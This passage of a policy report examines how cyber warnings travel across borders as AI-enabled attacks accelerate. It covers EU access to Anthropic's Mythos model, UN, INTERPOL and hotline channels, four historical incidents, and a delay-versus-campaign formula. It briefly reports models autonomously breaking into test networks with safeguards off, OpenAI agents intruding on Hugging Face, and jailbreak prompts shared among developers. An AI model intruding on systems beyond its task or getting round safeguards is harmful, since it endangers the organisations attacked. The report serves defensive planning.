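The EU had wanted to examine Mythos since Anthropic announced the first version in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA access, but that the EU first had to arrange adequate security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June, eleven days before the US order.

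On 10 September, just over 100 days after the offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The US controls were in force for only 18 of those days. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says the two sides spent months negotiating the nature and scope of access. US influence may have outlasted the controls, though, because at first only approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

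ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence, and it did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. According to an insider, the UK's AI Security Institute had not received it either, so the EU was not simply being treated worse than a Five Eyes country.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Before the Commission gained new powers on 2 August, a spokesperson said it would use them to obtain Mythos if necessary, IAPP reported. It is unclear whether this threat sped up the agreement.

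### How access to a model affects warnings

The US order restricted access to the models, which agencies can use to look for flaws and analyse attacks themselves. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the order also stopped Anthropic from warning the Portuguese response team about what it had found, for example by sending a server address.

Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. According to The Next Web, no European institution could see these findings. The banks most needed the list of flaws, or at least the ones that affected them. Without it, they could either wait for the software makers' patches or get the model and search for the flaws again. Sharing the list would have been quicker and would have put fewer copies of a dangerous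 tool into circulation.

Access deals can also determine who gets a warning first. Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to provide its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. It also agreed to take part in a new US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The post contains no such promise to any other government. An American agency might forward a warning to Portugal the same day, or hold it back while deciding whether a flaw would be useful for spying. Officials in Beijing could see this as the American version of their own rule, although Anthropic's commitments are narrower and no US law imposes a general two-day deadline.

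The European Commission wants its planned guidance on access to cover what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. It has not said what these measures would be, and the action plan that includes them is not legally binding, as The Record points out. European defenders could keep an open-weight model ready on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs. That would let them keep working, but it could not replace an AI developer's warnings about misuse, and the action plan has no backup for losing those warnings.

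### Channels open to almost everyone

Several channels connect governments that share no alliance. Most of them carry requests between officials, rather than a steady flow of indicators.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it carries | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN directory of contact points | Any UN member that names a contact; well over 100 have | Messages between diplomats or technical teams about serious incidents | Regular contact tests and an exercise; no public count of real cases |
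| 24/7 network of the UN cybercrime convention | States that ratify the convention | Urgent help with criminal investigations | None by early 2026, because the convention was not yet in force |
| INTERPOL | Police in 196 countries | Information on criminals, their servers and their victims | Regular international operations |
| OSCE contact points | 57 states, including the US, Russia and Ukraine | Questions and explanations about incidents that could cause conflict | Regular communication checks |
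| US–Russian cyber hotline | The two governments | Warnings and questions during a crisis | At least once, in October 2016 |

The UN directory opened in May 2024. A government names a diplomat and a technical contact, and other governments can write to them without going through UN staff. If an AI agent attacked clinics from a server in a country that Portugal has never dealt with, the directory would give the Portuguese team a name and a number. The directory does not oblige that person to answer, and it cannot send an indicator to every member's security tools.

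The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, took over in 2026 from the temporary working group that created the directory. Its members discuss rules of behaviour and how to help poorer states, and they decide by consensus. They could improve the directory, for instance by agreeing on a standard message for AI-enabled attacks, but the forum is too slow to handle an incident.

The UN cybercrime convention would create a network of contacts, one in each member country, available day and night. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi the following October. It takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and only a few had done so by early 2026. The network is meant to help investigators save logs, collect evidence and find suspects. Saving a log before a hosting company deletes it can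 be very useful, but it would not warn other potential victims.

INTERPOL has the clearest record of use. In Operation Secure, from January to April 2025, police in 26 countries took down more than 20,000 IP addresses and domains linked to password-stealing malware and notified over 216,000 victims and potential victims. Kaspersky, which FIRST had suspended three years earlier, helped supply the intelligence. However, INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political or military matters, so it is much better suited to an attack by a criminal gang than to one by a foreign intelligence service. An AI company may not know at first which kind of attacker it is dealing with.

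Hotlines are meant to keep states from mistaking an accident or a criminal attack for an act of war. In 2013, the US and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction link for this purpose in cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it shortly before the 2016 US election to warn Russia about interference. Russia received the message but could choose whether to respond.

### What governments outside the alliances ask for

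China's official position is more open than its vulnerability rule. Its Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020 called on technology companies to promptly tell partners and users about serious flaws in their products and to offer remedies. After the SharePoint attacks, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that countries should handle cybersecurity together through dialogue, according to TechRadar. China's ban on giving unpublished flaws to most foreigners makes such cooperation difficult. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in a Spanish company's software may tell the company, but may not turn to a response team abroad if the company does nothing.

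China also issues warnings. In October 2025, it accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, and its national response team published a technical analysis. Few Western hospitals would add indicators from such a report to their blocklists, but a defender can check the listed server addresses against old logs without accepting the accusation.

Russia was an early advocate of the UN directory. This fits its general preference for handling cyber incidents through governments and the UN, where it has a vote, rather than through associations that can suspend it.

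Non-aligned states have asked mainly for practical help. India proposed a UN portal to combine the contact directory, requests for assistance and information on training. The African Union's 2024 common position accepts that states have a duty to deal with harmful cyber activity on their territory and calls for capacity-building. The two are linked because a government can hardly stop an attack from a hijacked server if nobody has told it about the server.

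The EU's plans mostly concern its allies and partners. The European Commission titled the international part of its action plan "Working with like-minded partners" and wrote in some detail about the G7, bilateral partners and NATO. On the UN, it wrote only that the EU "will also continue engaging" there.

### When a warning is also a recipe

The best argument for excluding a state is that a description of an unpatched flaw also tells an attacker what to exploit. Suppose that warning one more country early would protect 50 clinics there, and that a leak would let attackers break into 5,000 organisations elsewhere. If every victim counts equally, the early warning is worthwhile only if the added chance of a leak, p, satisfies

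50 > p × 5,000, so p < 1 per cent.

A state that runs its own hacking operations may well exceed this limit, especially if its laws give the intelligence services a claim on the information. Once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw themselves, so a leak might lead to only 100 extra victims. The limit would then rise to 50 per cent, and there would be little reason to leave anyone out.

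The figures are invented, and governments do not usually give a victim in a rival country the same weight as one at home. But the difference between the two cases explains why excluding states outside the alliances makes more sense before a patch is available than after. Excluding them also makes less sense when the information is a server address, which would not help them attack anyone else.

Leaving a country out also leaves the warned countries less safe. Attackers often work through hijacked machines. If one is in the unwarned country, other countries can block it, but only its owner or the local authorities can clean it or recover its logs. An unwarned clinic may also share a supplier with a warned one, and an AI agent that gets into the unwarned clinic could use the supplier's connection to reach the other.

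The most serious risk is a mistaken accusation in a crisis. In October 2019, British and American agencies said that the Russian group Turla had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to attack others. A victim who saw only those servers would probably have blamed Iran. AI developers' own models could also lead to a mistaken accusation. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face during a dispute over Taiwan, the Chinese government would have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines. It might not have believed the true explanation, but it would have been more likely to if the explanation had come within hours, through a contact that both sides had already tested.

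This argument supports keeping communication channels open with rival states, but not telling them about unpatched flaws. A state that tells a rival "this was our test and we have stopped it" needs to give the time and the machines involved, but can leave out how the agent got in until there is a patch.

### Fixes to all, details to few

These differences suggest a graded answer, in which the sender decides separately about each part of a warning:

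| Part of the warning | Who should get it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and instructions for installing it | Everyone | At the same time |
| Server addresses and file hashes | All response teams, including rivals' | Immediately, unless this would expose a source |
| Location of a hijacked machine | The team in that country | Immediately |
| Exploit code | The software's maker and a few testers | Before the patch |
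| Prompts that got around a model's safeguards | Other AI developers | Immediately |
| Evidence of who was responsible | Allies, and the accused state if there is a risk of escalation | Once it is reliable |

The SharePoint dates allow a rough test of Microsoft's present tiers. If the tiers had applied to the patch of 8 July 2025, partners in the five-day tier would have received the details on 3 July and Chinese partners on the day of the patch. The attacks began on 7 July, so under them a leak from a Chinese partner could not have caused the attacks. But the tiers would have made no difference if the attackers had learned of the flaw in some other way, and the patch would still have been incomplete. Other partners would also have had five days to prepare their products, instead of up to two weeks.

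Warning is harder when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that has no patch. Defenders still need to be told what to do, such as taking the booking page offline, but other attackers can use that advice to work out where to look. AI makes this worse because a model may be able to find the flaw from a hint that would once have been too vague to use. The sender could leave out the technical explanation and give everyone the same advice at the same time. Delaying the advice for some countries would make sense only if few organisations there used the software, or if their governments were likely to exploit the flaw themselves.

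Equal release also favours those who can act quickly. A hospital in Germany with staff on duty might install a patch in an hour, while a clinic in Malawi might take months. During that time, attackers can study the patch to learn what to exploit. The software company can reduce this gap by updating the booking system automatically or hosting it centrally, so the clinic is protected even if its government never receives a warning.

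## What past coordinated responses show

Several attacks have forced defenders in many countries to respond at the same time. Of these, Conficker, WannaCry, Log4Shell and Salt Typhoon left enough of a public record to trace who warned whom and when. AI played no known part in any of the four, so they show how warnings spread when people have to write each new version of an attack themselves.

### Conficker (2008 to 2010)

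Conficker was a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, ahead of its usual schedule, because attackers already had working code for the flaw. The worm appeared four weeks later. One research institute's monitoring network recorded about 3,000 infected computers an hour on the afternoon of 20 November, and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. A security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

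The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that somebody else can control remotely. Each day, every machine generated the same list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these domains to give orders to the whole botnet. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could register the domains first.

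At first a small company, Support Intelligence, did much of this at its own expense, registering 500 names a day. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, describes how security researchers, the FBI and the companies that run domains such as .com met in Atlanta on 3 February, during an event ICANN had planned for other reasons. They formed what became the Conficker Working Group. The group also needed China to block names ending in .cn. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday, although sharing data on infected machines between China and the US later caused friction.

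The group announced itself on 12 February. Four days later, the author released a version that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Another version followed within weeks. Starting on 1 April, this version would choose from 50,000 domain names a day, spread over about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach registries in over 100 countries. Some of ICANN's contact details were out of date, some registries wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Most registries cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked all the names.

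The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that the working group largely kept the Conficker worm's author from controlling the botnet. But its strategy of blocking the domain names that infected machines would contact left almost no room for error. In March the working group missed two domain names, out of roughly 8,500 since its announcement (at 250 a day), and more machines upgraded to the worm's newest version as a result. In April the worm's author used direct connections between infected machines to install fake antivirus software on some of them.

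The group did not manage to clean the infected machines. A year after the worm appeared, it was still on five to thirteen million computers, and members called this part of the work an "absolute failure". Many owners were in countries where pirated copies of Windows were common, and the group had no good way to reach them.

The response also left out people who could have helped. Staff of US-CERT, the US government's response team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, almost four months after the worm appeared, although some members had been talking to government contacts privately. One researcher who joined late said "nobody invited us". The Rendon Group based its review mainly on interviews with 15 participants in the response, who may have judged their own work favorably. Nobody knows what the worm's author had planned, so it is also unclear how much damage the response prevented.

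### WannaCry (May 2017)

WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through another Windows flaw. The NSA had used this flaw for spying, and reportedly told Microsoft about it only after somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. On 12 May, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

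The best account of how the warnings worked, the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), covers only England's National Health Service. It reports that NHS Digital, the service's technology body, told hospital trusts on 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, and again on 28 April to install the patch. But NHS Digital could not force the trusts to act, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch was available.

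The warnings on the day itself were less orderly:

- Late morning: the first trusts report problems. Staff call various national bodies and the police.
- 1:06 p.m.: NHS England's emergency team gets its first notification.
- 4 p.m.: NHS England declares a major incident.
- 6:45 p.m.: officials settle that NHS England will lead the response.

WannaCry locked 34 NHS trusts out of devices. Another 46 reported disruption but were not counted as infected. Some of these had shut down their own email and other systems because no central advice had reached them in time. This was a sensible precaution, but it also cut them off from the advice when it came. Staff turned to WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked well. NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

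WannaCry was also the first real test of the EU's CSIRTs Network, then a few months old. ENISA set up a task force to support the national teams and called the response the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level. No public record shows when each team heard from the others, so it is hard to say whether the network saved time.

An individual researcher in England, Marcus Hutchins, did more to stop the worm. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address to study the traffic. The address turned out to be a kill switch, because the worm stopped locking machines if it got a response from it. Defenders normally block addresses that malware contacts, but blocking this one would have let the worm carry on, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had to tell organisations to leave it reachable. A variant with a different address appeared within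 two days, and another researcher registered that one.

The National Audit Office says WannaCry could have caused more disruption without the kill switch. Of the 34 trusts it locked out, 29 were in two regions that NHS England thinks the worm reached earlier in the day. The worst of the outbreak therefore ended because of a weakness in the worm and one person's curiosity, with little help from official warnings.

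### Log4Shell (December 2021)

Log4j is a free tool that programs use to record their activity. The Log4Shell flaw let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written message, which could be typed into a login box. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, so many organisations did not know they were using it.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, gives the dates that followed:

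- 29 November: the volunteers who maintain Log4j begin reviewing a fix in public, as is normal for open-source software.
- 9 December: a Chinese security company posts about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, and attempts to exploit it begin around the world.
- 10 December: Apache releases the fix. CISA and Germany's cybersecurity agency issue warnings.
- 13 December: CISA opens a public list of affected products, with help from the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre.
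- 15 December: the European Commission, ENISA, CERT-EU and the CSIRTs Network issue a joint statement.
- 22 December: agencies from the Five Eyes countries publish a joint advisory.

The joint advisory came 13 days after the flaw became public, which is fast for a document that five countries had to approve. One reason is that there was little to keep secret. The flaw was in public code, no country had intelligence sources to protect, and the advisory did not accuse any government. Almost every organisation also needed the same fix.

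Existing relationships helped too. CISA had recently set up its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative with industry. Its members shared 17 analyses with the agency days before publishing them, and CISA opened shared chat channels for exchanging indicators. Even so, many defenders first heard about the flaw on Twitter.

Defenders soon had more information than they could use. Researchers found further flaws in Log4j, and Apache released three more updates by 28 December. An organisation that installed the first fix on the day it came out might have had to repeat the work three times. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about 16 years of work for one person.

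The response helped least where organisations did not know where they used Log4j. Apache had no list of users to warn. Software bills of materials, which list the components in each product, should have helped, but none of the users the panel consulted had found vulnerable copies that way. The panel expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. This is limited evidence that the fast sharing worked, because the board also found no authoritative data on exploitation. Many organisations did not record it, and most reporting was voluntary. Some board members also worked for CISA or for companies that took part in the response.

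### Salt Typhoon (2021 to 2025)

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into telephone and internet companies to spy on their customers, including politicians. At some US companies, it reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The group had been active since at least 2021, but US officials later said the FBI began investigating only in late spring and early summer of 2024. The public learned of the intrusions from The Wall Street Journal that September.

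The US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice on securing telecom networks in December 2024. It told companies how to configure and monitor their equipment, but didn't list the group's servers for them to search for. On 27 August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published an advisory with the group's methods, the flaws it exploited and many of its server addresses, some of which were already four years old.

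Some of this delay was justified. Investigators needed time to find out how far the group had got, and according to the advisory, such attackers often watch administrators' email for signs that they have been noticed. If a company removes them from one machine too early, they can hide elsewhere. Thirteen countries also had to agree on the text. But the agencies had seen the group exploit only flaws that were already public, so they could probably have named those flaws much earlier without revealing how they had found the group.

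In February 2025 intruders, probably from Salt Typhoon, got into three network devices at a Canadian telecom company. They used a flaw in Cisco equipment that the vendor had released a patch for in October 2023. Canada had signed the December advice, so this company was about as well placed to receive a warning as any outside the US.

The FBI said in August 2025 that the group had victims in some 80 countries. Even if all 13 signatories were among them, the governments of about 67 affected countries did not sign. Some of these governments may have received private warnings, but the others had to wait for the public version.

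### The dates compared

| | Conficker | WannaCry | Log4Shell | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first know | October 2008 (flaw), 20 November (worm) | By March 2017 (flaw), 12 May (worm) | 24 November 2021 | By early summer 2024 |
| Patch | 23 October 2008 | 14 March 2017 | 10 December 2021 | 2023 for the Cisco flaw used in Canada |
| Large-scale attacks begin | 20 November 2008 | 12 May 2017 | 9 December 2021 | 2021 or earlier |
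| Outsiders get usable details | 22 November 2008 (Microsoft alert) | 17 March 2017 (NHS alert) | 9 to 10 December 2021 | December 2024 (advice), August 2025 (indicators) |
| Joint international response | February 2009 | 12 to 15 May 2017 | 15 and 22 December 2021 | 27 August 2025 |

The three fast responses were all to attacks that were easy to notice. WannaCry put a ransom demand on its victims' screens, and Conficker and Log4Shell produced huge amounts of suspicious traffic. Salt Typhoon tried to stay hidden, and the warning about it took years. An AI-enabled attack could be easy or hard to notice, but an agent that quietly copies patient lists would be closer to Salt Typhoon.

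### Failures that stayed secret

All four cases became public, and nobody can count the failures that stayed secret. If an agency withheld a warning and the victims never found out why they were attacked, there is no review to read. This can make the record look better than it is. Suppose warnings arrived in time in 20 of 40 attacks. If 80 per cent of the successes became public but only 20 per cent of the failures, people would know about 16 successes and four failures, and the success rate would look like 80 per cent instead of 50.

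The bias could also run toward failures, because a disaster like WannaCry always makes the news and a private phone call that stops an attack rarely does. The four cases therefore help show how responses succeed or fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

Even known failures do not always get a proper review. The Cyber Safety Review Board was examining Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. No public account of Salt Typhoon is as detailed as the one of Log4Shell.

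### Which lessons hold when the attack adapts

The Conficker worm is the best guide to an attack that changes in response to what defenders do. Its author released a new version four days after the Conficker Working Group announced itself, and may have started work on it before the announcement. An attacker with a capable AI model might produce a new version in hours or less.

#### Contacts made beforehand

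The Conficker group started quickly because most of its core members already knew each other, but it slowed down when they had to find people they didn't know at a hundred registries. The NHS had a plan for cyberattacks but had never rehearsed it locally, so hospitals did not know whom to call.

This lesson matters more when attacks adapt, because defenders have less time to find the right contact. But an adaptive attacker can also force defenders to work with people they have never met, as Conficker's author did by spreading the worm's domain names over so many countries. Piscitello notes that waiting even one day for a court order could hinder the response when the list of names changed daily. Registries and response teams therefore need to agree in advance on whom to call and what they may do without a new order.

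The contacts must also be reachable without email. Trusts that had disconnected their email could still use WhatsApp, but an official backup channel would have been safer than relying on staff to have each other's numbers.

#### One public source of truth

CISA's list of products affected by Log4Shell gave defenders one place to check, and researchers could send in additions. The NHS trusts that shut down their systems during the WannaCry attack on 12 May 2017 needed a similar source of information. WannaCry stopped running if it could reach a particular web address, so a hospital that followed the usual practice of blocking suspicious addresses would have made itself less safe without central advice to leave that one open.

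A public information page would be only partly suited to AI-enabled incidents. If the attack changes every few hours, a page that was correct in the morning may be misleading by the afternoon. Each entry would need a timestamp and an expiry date, and software would have to fetch updates automatically. The attacker can also read the page, and members of the Conficker Working Group suspected that the worm's author was reading even their private mailing list. A public page is therefore better for sharing patches and describing behaviour that the attacker cannot easily change than for discussing what defenders will do next.

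The fix for Log4Shell may also have revealed the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose, but could not confirm, that the Chinese security company had found the flaw by studying a test version of the fix, which Apache had made public on 6 December, three days before the post. A model that checks every public code change could find such a flaw within minutes, so open-source projects may have to publish the warning and the fix together.

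#### Patching as the slowest step

In all four cases, the flaws the attackers used already had a patch, or one was released before large-scale attacks began or within a day of their start. The delay came after the patches were available. NHS organisations had eight weeks to act on the first alert before WannaCry, and the Canadian telecom company had 16 months, so faster sharing would have done little to help either.

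Reminders alone were not enough to get organisations to fix vulnerabilities. After WannaCry, the NHS began requiring organisations to confirm they had installed the patch, and 44 per cent of GP practices had done so by Sunday evening. During the Log4Shell response, the US consumer protection regulator threatened legal action against companies that failed to take reasonable steps, and anecdotal reports suggest the threat prompted many of them to act.

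Patching still works against an adaptive attacker, because new malware cannot get in through a flaw that has been fixed. But the attacker may look for another flaw, and AI makes that search easier. Defenders could then have to patch many products repeatedly, as they did with Log4j in December 2021. The National Audit Office found that managing firewalls properly would have protected even unpatched NHS organisations from WannaCry. Measures like this, which do not depend on a particular flaw, become more valuable when the next flaw is hard to predict.

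#### Cutting the attacker off

Conficker and WannaCry both depended on web addresses that defenders could take over. Taking them over protected computers whose owners had never heard of the threat, which no warning could do. This lesson carries over least well, because Conficker's author responded by adding thousands of addresses and then direct connections between infected machines, and a more careful author would have left out WannaCry's kill switch.

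AI-enabled attacks sometimes depend on an account with an AI developer, which is a similar weak point. Closing the account, as Anthropic did during the 2025 espionage campaign, may delay the attacker by only hours or days, and defenders elsewhere can use that time only if the developer warns them immediately. The Conficker group gave defenders far more time, yet millions of machines were still infected a year later.

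## Measuring whether a warning arrives in time

A two-day delay in a warning does little harm if the attacker works through a list of hospitals over several months, but it makes the warning useless if an AI agent attacks all of them in one evening. Judging whether a warning is fast enough therefore means comparing its delay with the length of the attack, which takes a short formula.

### A formula for the warning delay

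Let L be the warning delay: the time to recognise the attack, write it up, clear the record, send it and act on it, with receiving counted as part of sending. Let D be the length of the campaign, from the first target to the last. If the attacker strikes evenly over that period, a share L/D of the targets has been hit before anyone can use the warning. The warning can protect at most the rest:

share protected ≤ max(0, 1 − L/D)

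Suppose an attacker plans to break into 100 clinics, ten a day. A warning that arrives after one day is too late for ten clinics but can still protect the other 90.

| Length of campaign | Warning delay | Most that a warning can protect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 90% |
| 10 days | 12 days | None |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | None |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 92% |

Because the times add up, speeding up one step saves only the time that step took. Suppose that in the six-hour campaign an AI developer needs three hours to recognise the attack, one to write it up and two to clear the record for sharing. Even if software then sends and applies the warning within seconds, L is six hours, and the warning comes too late to protect anyone.

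### Where the formula breaks down

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that every target receives the warning and acts on it equally fast. If only 40 of every 100 clinics act, a one-day warning in the ten-day campaign protects 36 per cent of all clinics instead of 90. Targets also act at widely different speeds. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to test and install patches, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. If half the clinics act after a day and the other half after 45 days, the warning protects 45 per cent.

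The formula also measures time from the first break-in, while the warning delay usually runs from the first detection, so any time the break-in goes unnoticed has to be added to L. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the incidents Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. If detection took that long, the typical victim of a ten-day campaign would notice only after the campaign had ended. But a warning needs just one victim to notice early. If each of the ten clinics hit on the first day has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that day, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

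Attackers rarely hit their targets at an even rate. If half the targets are hit on the first day, a warning that arrives at the end of that day can protect only the other half. A worm spreads slowly at first and then speeds up, because each infected machine infects others. If the number of new victims doubles every day for ten days, only 3 per cent of the eventual victims have been hit after five days, and half are still untouched after nine.

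A warning can also prevent a theft after a break-in. Suppose the warning takes three days, and the attacker needs two days inside a clinic before stealing anything. When the warning arrives, the attacker has already broken into 30 of the 100 clinics, but 20 of those 30 could still stop the theft. They would have to find and remove an intruder, which is much harder than blocking an address. If the attacker needs only 72 minutes, almost none of the 30 could stop the theft.

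### How fast attackers move

#### From break-in to theft

The 72-minute figure comes from Unit 42, the incident response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Paris Peace Forum calls it the median for the fastest intrusions, but ENISA calls it the median for intrusions generally. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, refers only to "the fastest cases", which may have contributed to the discrepancy.

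The full version, Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), gives the overall median as two days, 40 times ENISA's figure. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 in 2024. The 72 minutes must be the slowest time in that quarter rather than its median, because 22 per cent of all intrusions led to theft in under an hour. If it were the median, only an eighth would have done so within 72 minutes.

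These were serious incidents in which the victim called for outside help, so they may not represent attacks in general. It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Unit 42 credits AI with a large part, and cut the time to 25 minutes in its own simulation of an AI-assisted attack. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Better teamwork has also made criminals faster. In 2022, a group that had broken into a network took a median of more than eight hours to hand over access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance.

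Whether a warning sent abroad arrives in time depends less on how long the attacker spends inside each victim than on how long the whole campaign lasts. An attacker who needs 72 minutes per clinic but attacks them one after another leaves time to warn the later ones. AI could reduce that time mainly by letting attackers work in parallel. Unit 42 describes attackers using AI to try hundreds of targets at once and then focus on those where they find a weakness.

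#### From patch to exploit

Google measures time to exploit from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Kutscher estimates an average of minus seven days, meaning attacks began a week before the patch came out.

The average can be negative because it includes zero-days. A negative average does not by itself show that exploitation "typically occurs before a patch exists", as CERT-EU concludes. If attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 88 days before it, the mean is (9 × 2 − 88)/10 = −7 days, even though most of the attacks came after the patch.

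A warning can help against later attackers even when the first attack comes before the patch. At least two groups exploited the 2025 SharePoint flaws as zero-days, and three more groups began exploiting them after Microsoft released further patches in late July.

Publishing the details also alerts attackers. Unit 42 found that they begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes, so a clinic that reads the announcement the next morning may be in more danger than it was the day before.

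#### What models can do alone

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months for cyber tasks since late 2024. Three months before making that estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The length grows roughly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with less than threefold at the older one.

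The measure is the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with a fixed computing budget. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Both models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which were up to 12 hours long, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI does not appear to have published a later doubling time.

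The 4.7-month doubling time means that attackers can leave longer pieces of work to a model, and so run more attacks at once without hiring more people. It does not imply that the duration of an attack halves every 4.7 months.

AISI's newest result, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), gives a better idea of speed. Two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker could run the model against 30 networks at the same time for about $1,500. If every run went as well as the quickest, the attacker would break into all 30 within five and a half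 hours, more than 18 hours before an early warning filed at the EU's 24-hour deadline.

Real attacks would probably go less smoothly, because in the test OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But the result makes the six-hour campaign in the table a reasonable case to plan for.

### How slowly indicators travel

Many organisations get indicators from feeds, which are lists of suspicious addresses and file hashes maintained by security companies and volunteers. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020) followed 17 free feeds for 14 months and found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before they appeared. An entry that appears after 20 days is too late to protect anyone from a ten-day campaign, but it could still protect up to two-thirds of the targets of a 60-day campaign.

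Paying for a feed may not solve the problem. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared the indicators of two leading commercial providers. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both providers tracked, an average of only 2.5 to 4 per cent of the indicators appeared in both feeds. Those shared indicators reached one feed about a month after the other. Li and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, and also found that most entries appeared in only one feed.

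Low overlap between the two feeds is harder to interpret than lateness. The providers have different customers, so each may see a different part of the same group's activity, and a hospital that bought both feeds would learn more. But if a hospital has only one feed, an indicator missing from that feed never reaches it, so the delay is infinite. If a feed covers a share k of the attacker's servers, the maximum share of targets it can protect falls to k × (1 − L/D). With 4 per cent coverage, even an instant feed would protect at most 4 per cent of targets.

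The customers in Bouwman's study seemed less worried about this than one might expect from the numbers. The 14 security professionals interviewed mainly wanted to save their analysts' time. A short, well-explained report on a group may do that better than a complete list of its servers.

Much information never enters a feed, and making feeds faster would not change that. In the measurement that Vasan and colleagues cite, 17 per cent of security vendors share intelligence. If all of them are among the 67 per cent that analyse threats, only about one in four vendors that analyse threats passes anything on.

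#### The US automated programme

CISA's machine-to-machine programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, was designed to remove the delay in sending. However, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in a 2024 report that the number of indicators shared through it had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The number of participants dropped from 304 to 135. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving data from its system.

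The volume of shared indicators reportedly recovered to about 10 million in 2024. This total is a poor measure of success because one large contributor can change it by millions, and it does not show how old the indicators were or whether anyone blocked an attack with them. A more useful figure would be the median time from the first detection of an address to its appearance in participants' blocklists.

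The fall also shows how fragile such a programme can be. The system for sending warnings still worked, but contributors had stopped supplying information. A European version, which one security expert has proposed, would need several large contributors so that it did not depend on any one of them.

### The strategic warnings of 2026

A strategic warning has a different deadline. It should arrive before attackers get the capability it describes, early enough for organisations to prepare. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, public bodies took from a few weeks to about three months to tell organisations what it meant for them:

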